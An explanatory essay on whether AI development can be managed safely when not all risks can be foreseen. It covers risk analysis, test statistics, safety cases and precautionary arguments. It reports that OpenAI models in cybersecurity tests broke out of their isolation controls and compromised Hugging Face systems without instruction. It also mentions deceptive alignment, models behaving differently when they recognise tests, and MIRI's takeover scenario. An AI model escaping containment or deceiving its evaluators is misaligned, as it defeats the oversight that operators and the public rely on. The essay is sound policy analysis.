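# Can technological development be managed safely when its risks cannot all be foreseen?

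## The question and the ideas it rests on

Safety work on a new technology begins with a list of hazards, or possible sources of harm. Engineers test for these hazards, add safeguards where the results are poor, then decide whether to go ahead. The list is always incomplete, because nobody can write down a danger that no one has thought of. This is true of cars, medicines, and software. In 2026 the main case is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

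On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, covers the dangers one at a time in more than 200 pages. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it applied safeguards as though it would. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon. It also found that the model fell well short of its own researchers at AI research. Recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left the company less sure about the danger that a model might act against its operators' intentions with catastrophic results, so it raised its estimate of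 that risk from "very low" to "low", but still released the model.

Two weeks earlier, its competitor OpenAI had held back on training rather than release. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models had broken through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the models' behavior from smaller runs.

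Neither company had a complete list of dangers, and no serious party to the debate thinks one is available. The parties disagree about what a developer or a government should do without one.

### Three kinds of ignorance

An insurer that covers ten thousand young drivers knows from past years roughly how many will crash, though not which ones. It knows both the kind of harm to expect and roughly how likely it is.

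Before a new medicine is tested, doctors may know what harm it could do but not how likely that harm is. For example, they know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and how serious it is, and that many drugs strain the liver. They do not yet know how likely this drug is to cause it at a given dose. The economist Frank Knight described this condition in 1921, and economists still call it Knightian uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating AI catastrophes, uses drug side effects to show how tractable such uncertainty can be. Researchers know what to count, so a large enough trial lets them estimate the probability.

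No one can count cases of a danger that no one has thought of. A car buyer in 1908 could worry about collisions, but not about leaded petrol or the air quality of cities full of cars, because nobody had yet foreseen those problems. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call this "radical uncertainty". It includes unforeseen risks, which are ways of causing harm that no one had identified when the safety decision was made.

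A developer can estimate the chance of each listed hazard and add the chances up, but this treats any hazard missing from the list as if it had no chance of happening.

People can imagine dangers they had not thought of before if they make a deliberate effort. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires American insurers to do this. In one exercise, which Carpenter and colleagues reproduce, insurers had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in downtown Atlanta, given the street corner, hour and wind direction. No such attack had happened, but underwriters could estimate the losses once someone had described it. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to do this routinely for frontier AI, with some people inventing catastrophes and others estimating the losses. They accept that the method cannot uncover every unimagined danger.

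### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

People can learn about a technology's dangers by imagining them or from experience. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of learning from experience: learning by doing, which means building and using more of the technology, and learning by waiting, which means keeping its scale fixed and seeing what emerges over time. Learning by doing risks spreading a dangerous technology that no one can then withdraw, while learning by waiting delays any benefits.

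How much weight each downside deserves depends on whether a mistake is reversible. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, illustrates this with a two-period model in which a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each period. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* and may also cause damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially believes that the damage is real with probability *μ*. If it is, the chance of a warning in the first period equals the fraction of full adoption chosen, from 0 with no adoption to 1 with full adoption.

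For example, let *b* be 1, *d* be 3 and *μ* be 40%, and let the second period count for 90% as much as the first. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it reveals whether the damage is real. If it is, the planner withdraws the technology and the second period is worth nothing; otherwise, the second period is worth 1. That adds 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, on average, so adopting at once is worth 0.34 overall, even though the planner expects a loss in the first period.

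If adoption is instead permanent, the planner learns just as much but cannot act on it. The average loss of 0.2 recurs, for a total of −0.38. Staying out is best, because a smaller first step also loses on average. If *μ* is lowered to 35%, though, the best first step is a little under half of full adoption. Small changes in a probability that nobody knows well can thus change the best choice from staying out to adopting partially.

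The model also assumes that warnings come only from use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans calls their assumption "lab learning". Which assumption fits depends on the hazard. A laboratory can test whether an AI model can answer virology questions without releasing it, but it is much harder for the laboratory to find out what millions of users will think of doing with the model. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that some side effects may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough, in which case a short large trial and a long small one would both miss them.

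Irreversible harm, meaning harm that no one can undo or recover from, is also different from permanent adoption. It can come from a product that is easy to withdraw. For example, a manufacturer can recall a drug, but the recall does not reverse the injuries the drug has already caused.

### Safety in use and safety in development

Jason Crawford, who writes on the history and philosophy of technological progress, makes a related distinction between what he calls operational safety and development safety. Operational safety deals with harms from things that already exist. Road engineers, for example, have crash records and can try a new junction to see whether crashes fall. Development safety deals with technology that does not exist yet, so people have to reduce the harm ahead of time, using theory or small early tests.

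A frontier AI company can learn from the recorded failures of its released models, but the model it is training has no record yet. AI developers replace their designs often, and it is uncertain how far the old record applies to a new model. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, similarly observes that operators of complex systems such as reactors come to understand a stable design over time, but that a significant innovation sets back their understanding because it changes several routes to failure at once.

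### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why timing is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

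Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 its design and use were open to change, but its consequences could not yet be seen. Decades later the consequences were easy to measure, but whole economies had come to depend on the car, which made it hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to growing interdependence, since changing one developed technology requires changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a widely used technology is also politically hard to change, because some groups have an interest in keeping it and because its benefits tend to be immediate and private while its harms tend to be delayed and shared.

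Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he focused on control. He advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. In practice, this means keeping several options open and choosing many small units over a few huge ones. He admitted that such flexibility is usually expensive.

Croy objects that a developer has to decide how much to spend on catching errors, which requires some idea of how bad the errors will be. In 1908 nobody could have priced a program to monitor exhaust fumes, because nobody knew the fumes would be a problem. So if prediction really is impossible, Collingridge's remedy gives no guidance on how much to spend on correctability. Croy's answer is that ignorance is never so complete. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than their predecessors could have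 said about the petrol car in 1908, and with most technologies forecasters know something but not everything.

The record since 1980 supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have often controlled the dangers of new technology well, especially when a new product causes harm in a familiar way. For example, a new engine still emits gases that chemists understand. Control has been less successful when the technology causes harm in a new way, when the danger depends heavily on how people respond to the invention, or when the technology consists of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that last description very closely, so the dilemma is probably more severe for AI than it was for car exhausts.

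### What frontier AI developers do for safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* divides AI risk management into identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. The later steps all depend on which risks are identified in the first.

Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous. In two tests of Mythos 5.1, the model had to plan every step of acquiring a pathogen. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, has people act as attackers. Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time.

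Published safety frameworks tie such results to decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. The company will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026 early evidence suggested that a model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and partly for this reason OpenAI tightened the rules for training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* recounts that such frameworks became standard among AI companies after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require developers to disclose or document parts of this work.

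Companies monitor their systems both internally and after release to find what the tests missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring as a source for its risk assessments. For training and internal tests with tools, OpenAI runs automated detectors on its stronger models and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, an example of the extra resources that Collingridge said flexibility would require.

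A developer offers a safety assurance when it uses such tests and arguments to support a claim that its system is safe enough. A safety case is a stricter form, common in aviation and nuclear power. It is a written, structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards. There is little evidence on how well any of these practices reduce real-world harm, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes partly to a lack of incident reporting.

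### Three views of what to do

Supporters of the precautionary view think development should wait until its developers have shown that it is safe. Supporters of iterative deployment would release systems in steps and use each release to make the next one safer. They argue that steady progress exposes problems while there is still time to fix them. Crawford's *Draft for comment* on a philosophy of safety also argues that progress helps guard against unknown risks. Advocates of pacing would slow the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic gave this reason for pausing the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

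## Why a safety assurance cannot cover every risk

The argument that no safety assurance can cover every risk runs as follows:

1. A safety assurance covers only the ways of causing harm that its authors have listed, tested for or argued about.
2. With a new and complex technology, nobody can show that these are all the ways there are.
3. A way of causing harm that the authors missed may be likely enough, or severe enough, to reverse their verdict.
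4. A safety assurance therefore cannot show, on its own, that the total risk is acceptably low.

Some designs limit the harm from any cause, so the most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that an assurance covers only the risks its writers thought of. Without such a limit, assurances fall short for four separate reasons: lists of risks are incomplete, tests are too few, arguments contain mistakes, and parts that are safe alone can fail in combination. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

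### Lists leave things out

According to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of rows. An analyst finds the chance of serious harm by adding up the probabilities of the rows with serious damage, so a scenario missing from the table adds nothing to the total.

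Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake in it. He would have said that reaching in for his letters was perfectly safe, because he had not considered that a snake might be inside.

Critics raised the same problem against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report that estimated the chances and consequences of nuclear accidents. They argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis is incomplete and nobody should trust it. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a row called "other" to the list, for everything nobody has thought of. This makes the list complete by definition, and the analyst then has to decide what probability to give that row. The analyst always has one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet, because any scenario that had happened would have its own row.

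Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a record without unlisted accidents should lower the estimate of their risk. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that such accidents strike a type of plant once in 100 years or once in 10,000 years. Ten years without one lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 48%. After 500 plant-years without one, it falls below 1%. A long record can greatly reduce the estimate in the "other" row, but a frontier AI model that its developer replaces within months never accumulates one.

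The calculation also needs a starting probability, which is largely guesswork for a row with no description. Carpenter and colleagues argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can describe the events they refer to. They also warn of what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. The "other" row is useful because it makes the omission visible, but it does not measure the omitted risks.

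The list also depends on who draws it up and how. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) observe in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. Garrick (2018) looks back on more than 60 years in the field in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* and names incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of risk analysis, even for nuclear power, which people often call its most mature application.

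Garrick thought some of this was avoidable. He said analysts know how to do fuller studies but do not do them because regulations do not require them. His example was the Fukushima accident of 2011, where one reactor lost its cooling partly because people had not fully understood how its safety valves would behave under degraded conditions. With more effort, analysts could have included that scenario in their studies, but more effort would help much less with dangers that nobody has the concepts to describe.

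### Tests are too few

Testers sometimes stumble on hazards that nobody listed. But it takes a great many tests to find a rare failure.

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% upper limit, a statistician looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

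Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever a paper reports a complication rate of zero.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the tests support only the claim that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. In a billion similar uses, that would allow up to about 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show it. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

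Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the rule assumes independent trials. If the 10,000 tests are small variations on 50 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, which would raise the limit to about 6%. The tests must also resemble real use.

Language models make all of these conditions harder to meet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Its method estimates, for each test query, the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful output, even if it usually refuses. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so a small test can forecast the risk across many more queries. When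 900 queries were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. But the method can only forecast harms that someone has already named, such as instructions for making chlorine gas.

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off at a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then searched the replies for misbehavior, including kinds not yet on their list. For GPT-5.4, they set the threshold for detecting new misbehavior at about 0.003% of traffic. That is a tenth of the limit from 10,000 clean tests, but misbehavior just below it could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion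 conversations. Some estimates were also far off. For one known misbehavior, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in actual use was 35.2.

A different statistical tool estimates how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts. Suppose a company has logged 1,000 incidents, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next incident has about a 4% chance (40 in 1,000) of being a new kind. If each incident were taken out of the log in turn and compared with the other 999, those 40 would have no match. Each would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest, so the next incident should be new about as often.

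*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how Böhme used this idea in software testing to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal something new. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from people trying out a program before release. The paper's upper bound holds only on average. In a simulated program with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value in 57% of runs.

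The estimate also needs data on how often users meet each defect. AI incident databases do not provide this because many rely on voluntary reports, which may favor the incidents that attract the most attention, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Even with perfect data, the 4% would be only a frequency and would not show whether the new incidents would all be trivial or include a catastrophe.

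### Arguments contain mistakes

Nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe, so assurances about catastrophes rest heavily on argument and calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The probability people actually want is

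P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The risk from a catastrophe happening when the argument is sound is then about one in a billion. The risk from one happening when the argument is flawed is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so refining the original calculation would hardly reduce it.

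The chance that a safety argument contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may be in the theory, in the model built from it or in the calculations. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

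The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be only about two in a billion. The formula shows that risk may come from the argument failing, but it doesn't provide the probabilities.

If a report that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk is probably higher, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. Correcting for possible flaws matters little when the claimed risk is already large, since a risk of 10% might only become 10.001%.

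A second argument can help if its flaws are independent of those in the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Independence is hard to get with AI, though. A test of what a model can do and a test of whether it obeys instructions may both depend on the model behaving the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, so both can give wrong results if it doesn't.

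According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers do not claim anything so precise. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it described the risk that the model would act against its operators with catastrophic results as "low" and did not give a probability. If a developer ever claimed a one-in-a-billion risk based on a single argument, the formula would be a good reason not to believe the number.

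### Safe parts can fail together

Testing each part of a system separately does not test how the parts work together. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three, and the order and timing of failures add more cases to test.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. In such a system, faults that would be harmless on their own can combine to cause a disaster. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

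Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 a relief valve there stuck open, but a control-room light led the operators to believe it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he considered them a property of the system, whether or not they are frequent, so his theory does not give an accident rate.

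In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the risk analyst Epstein adds that testing changes which failures remain. He cites his colleague Herb Hecht, who found that failures in well-tested software come disproportionately from rare conditions, often several at once, and have worse consequences than other failures. Testing has already removed the common, milder faults. A good test record is therefore evidence that failures will be fewer, but not that they will be mild. Epstein believes the same is true of chemical and nuclear plants, but offers no comparable data.

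Hecht also found that every program that failed under three rare conditions also failed, perhaps less severely, under two, and that three-quarters of those that failed under two also failed under one. Engineers who investigate small, odd failures can therefore catch some of the dangerous combinations early.

### What makes AI harder

Unlike an engine, a frontier AI model has no fixed purpose, so its dangers depend on what users ask of it, which tools it can use and which other systems it is connected to. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Several catalogues of AI risks exist, but a long one can seem complete even if it omits some risks.

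Many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products and large numbers of people have started using them, but developers often assess the model well before then. Companies have no standard way to list everything an AI product depends on, so problems can arise where systems connect without anyone having checked those connections. Most tests examine one model on its own, although developers increasingly use models as agents that work with each other. Combinations of small faults are hardest to find under these conditions.

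Researchers do not agree on which events an assurance should rule out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine how researchers have approached safety cases for frontier AI. Some count only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, while others include any help with making weapons. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazard only once it threatens damage on that scale, and who should decide.

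Developers often avoid this problem by setting thresholds for what a model can do, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. Aviation and nuclear regulators instead limit how likely a given harm may be. A capability threshold is easier to test, but it doesn't account for who might use the capability or how well their targets can defend themselves.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize how researchers build these safety cases. Typically, a developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities or behavior, finds none and concludes that it is safe to release. They point out that aircraft engineers also test their planes, but base their case for safety mainly on decisions made throughout the design. AI developers following this approach would first try to eliminate each hazard, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. They would then make the remaining hazards less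 likely or less severe, record the risk that is left and name someone responsible for accepting it. They would keep updating the case until they retired the system.

The AI researcher Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of building a case that their system is safe. Feakins and colleagues respond that building a proper safety case mostly means gathering such evidence, from the start of development onwards.

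They are right that a safety case based only on finding no problems is weak, as the rule of three shows. Careful design adds a separate reason for confidence, but it does not make the list of hazards complete. Their worked example covers only two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They also expect formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system, to be hard to apply to large neural networks.

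### Limiting what a system can do

The best reply to the incompleteness argument is that an assurance need not list every way harm could happen if it can limit how severe the harm could be. The designer of a toy that runs on two small batteries does not have to imagine every fault to rule out a fatal electric shock, because the batteries do not hold enough energy at a high enough voltage. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the design fixes the maximum possible damage, so the scenarios missing from the table matter much less.

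*Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) offers a more reasonable test of completeness. It accepts that the number of possible futures is infinite, and considers a set of scenarios comprehensive when the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect the judgment of whether the system is safe. If the damage is firmly limited, even a short list of scenarios can meet that standard.

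We can sometimes limit the probability of harm in the same way. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas consider defects that users cannot reach until developers have fixed another defect. However many of these hidden defects there are, they cannot affect more users than go through that part of the program. But this limits only the number of people affected, and a single affected user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

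Even a good physical limit covers only some kinds of harm. The toy's batteries are too weak to electrocute a child, but the child can still swallow one. The designer can skip listing every electrical fault but still needs to identify the kinds of harm to limit.

The approach works well for narrow or weak AI. A program that can only classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or suspicious may miss a cancer, but it cannot write a computer virus. Developers use similar reasoning about general models when they argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model cannot find or exploit any weakness in a computer network, no prompt will make it do so.

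The argument has three difficulties with more capable models. One is that tests may underestimate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give the model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. If the model fails a task, the test then shows only that it could not do the task under those conditions.

Second, the dangerous ability is often the same one that makes the model useful. A model that can find security flaws for a system's owner can also find them for an attacker. A developer who removed the ability would lose much of the product's value.

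The remaining option is to leave the model's capabilities intact and restrict its access, for example by cutting it off from the internet or letting it change only certain files. This reduces the number of ways it can cause harm, but only as long as the restrictions hold. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, models broke through the controls meant to isolate them. Unlike a barrier against a battery's 3 volts, such controls have to withstand attempts to find a way around them. A model can also act through people, who may run its code or follow its advice, so cutting its network connection does not remove all of its influence.

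For capable AI, limits on access can strengthen a safety assurance, but the argument that those limits will hold may itself contain a mistake.

### Why incompleteness does not settle the decision

If incomplete knowledge of the risks were enough to rule out an activity, it would rule out every alternative too, because each alternative has risks that nobody has identified. Kaplan and Garrick made this point to critics who concluded that nobody should build nuclear reactors. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on judging catastrophic risks, likewise treats doing nothing as another option that people have to assess with the same imprecise probabilities.

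Every option has unlisted risks, but they need not be equally large. A power station of a type that has run for decades probably has fewer surprises left than a new design, and the worst surprise from a solar panel is likely to be much smaller than the worst from a reactor. Keeping an existing AI model in use while delaying its successor has unlisted risks too, but developers have at least seen how people use the existing one. Comparing these risks can therefore favor waiting in one case and going ahead in another, such as when the new system replaces something known to be dangerous.

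Another objection is that taking unlisted dangers seriously would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. That answer relies on separate evidence about AI, because an incomplete list of dangers does not make any particular disaster likely.

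Because no list of risks is sure to be complete, two simple rules for releasing a technology run into trouble. Developers who had to prove that no unlisted danger remained could never release anything, even a product safer than the ones people already use. But if they only had to pass a list of tests, they could release a system whose worst dangers nobody had thought to include. Kaplan and Garrick argue that people can reasonably accept a risk only after weighing its benefits and costs against those of the other options. For a technology with unforeseen risks, that means asking how bad the worst surprise could be, whether people could recover from it, and how much they would learn by waiting or by going ahead.

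## The view that development should wait until safety is shown

An unforeseen danger might kill everyone. Supporters of the precautionary view argue that where this is a realistic possibility, the people who want to develop a technology must first show that it is safe, and critics do not have to prove that it is dangerous. On this view, not knowing whether a system is safe is a reason to wait.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, published a blunt version of the argument in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view, not the whole institute's. OpenAI's page named "embracing uncertainty" as a principle and described learning about safety from iterative deployment. The author replies that if superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses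 people in every field, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. If a company admits the danger, the author writes, "it's on them to demonstrate that it will not cause everyone to die".

The author compares OpenAI's attitude to a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement that questioned the statistics on smoking and lung cancer, and to a 1997 Mobil advertisement claiming that science could not yet explain global warming but probably would within a decade. In both cases, companies used gaps in the science to play down the harm their products might do. The comparison is weaker on evidence than on motives, because researchers in 1954 already had data on smokers, while nobody has yet studied a superintelligence. The author replies that some experiments are too dangerous to run, and that people can learn what a more intelligent species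 can do to others from the last 50,000 years, without building a rival to themselves.

### Rio and Wingspread

Environmental agreements have used similar reasoning, called the precautionary principle, since the 1980s. At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment from serious or irreversible damage. The agreement does not require anyone to take such measures.

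According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and others produced a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under their version, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The damage no longer had to be serious or irreversible, and the measures no longer had to be cost-effective. The group also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, as MIRI's author does with OpenAI.

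According to Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, every version of the principle has three adjustable parts: how much evidence of the threat there must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. One version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of such harm before replacing the activity with a feasible alternative, if one exists.

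The first of these would ban almost everything, so philosophers who defend the principle often add a plausibility test. Hopster notes that the climate ethicist Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement", and that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to "realistic outcomes".

### Gardiner's rule for catastrophes

Gardiner's own, narrower version applies to catastrophes. It relies on the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

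*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) traces this use of maximin to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He knew that maximin is usually a poor rule, but he thought it was rational in this case because the choosers cannot estimate their chances or change their minds later, and only one of their options has a worst outcome they could live with.

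As Steel reports, Gardiner would use maximin when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
2. The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Every alternative to the precaution might end in catastrophe.

Outside such cases, cautious rules can contradict each other. Suppose a new technology will turn out to be either safe or harmful, with these values:

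| | If it is safe | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favors waiting, because the worst outcome is 0 if we wait and −10 if we go ahead. Minimax regret, another rule that scholars have linked to precaution, favors the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Waiting could mean missing out on 100, while going ahead could turn out at most 10 worse than waiting, so this rule favors going ahead. If the worst outcome of going ahead is −1,000 instead of −10, both rules favor waiting.

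Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions, like that last change, make the decision so easy that rules which usually conflict give the same answer, so the case offers little guidance for harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* also rejects Gardiner's attempt to find a central rule, arguing that no single formula covers the varied precautions people take in navigation.

People dispute whether frontier AI meets each of the four conditions. Some who want to halt development believe they know roughly how likely a catastrophe is, and if they are right, they do not need a special rule for cases where the probability is unknown. If one company pauses, another could still cause the catastrophe. People also disagree about how much would be lost by pausing, and supporters of iterative deployment argue that careful steps keep mistakes small enough to fix.

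### What MIRI and Irving would stop, and for how long

MIRI's *The Problem* argues for a halt. It says that AI will keep improving past human level, and that systems able to finish long, difficult projects will pursue goals persistently. According to the paper, developers cannot reliably choose those goals because they "grow" a neural network through training without understanding how it works inside. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would compete with people for resources and control, and win. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

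MIRI thinks that not knowing what a superintelligence would do should not reassure anyone, because most of the goals it might have would be fatal to humanity. Uncertainty does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as a lottery ticket that will either win or lose does not have a 50% chance of winning. This argument depends on which goals training produces, so people who think training usually produces something close to the intended goal will not accept it.

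Geoffrey Irving is less pessimistic but also concludes that developers should pause now. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and now holds the same post at Resolution. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He does not claim that the number is precise, and chose it because several basic disputes about AI safety remain open and he doubts that anyone will settle them before it is too late to change course.

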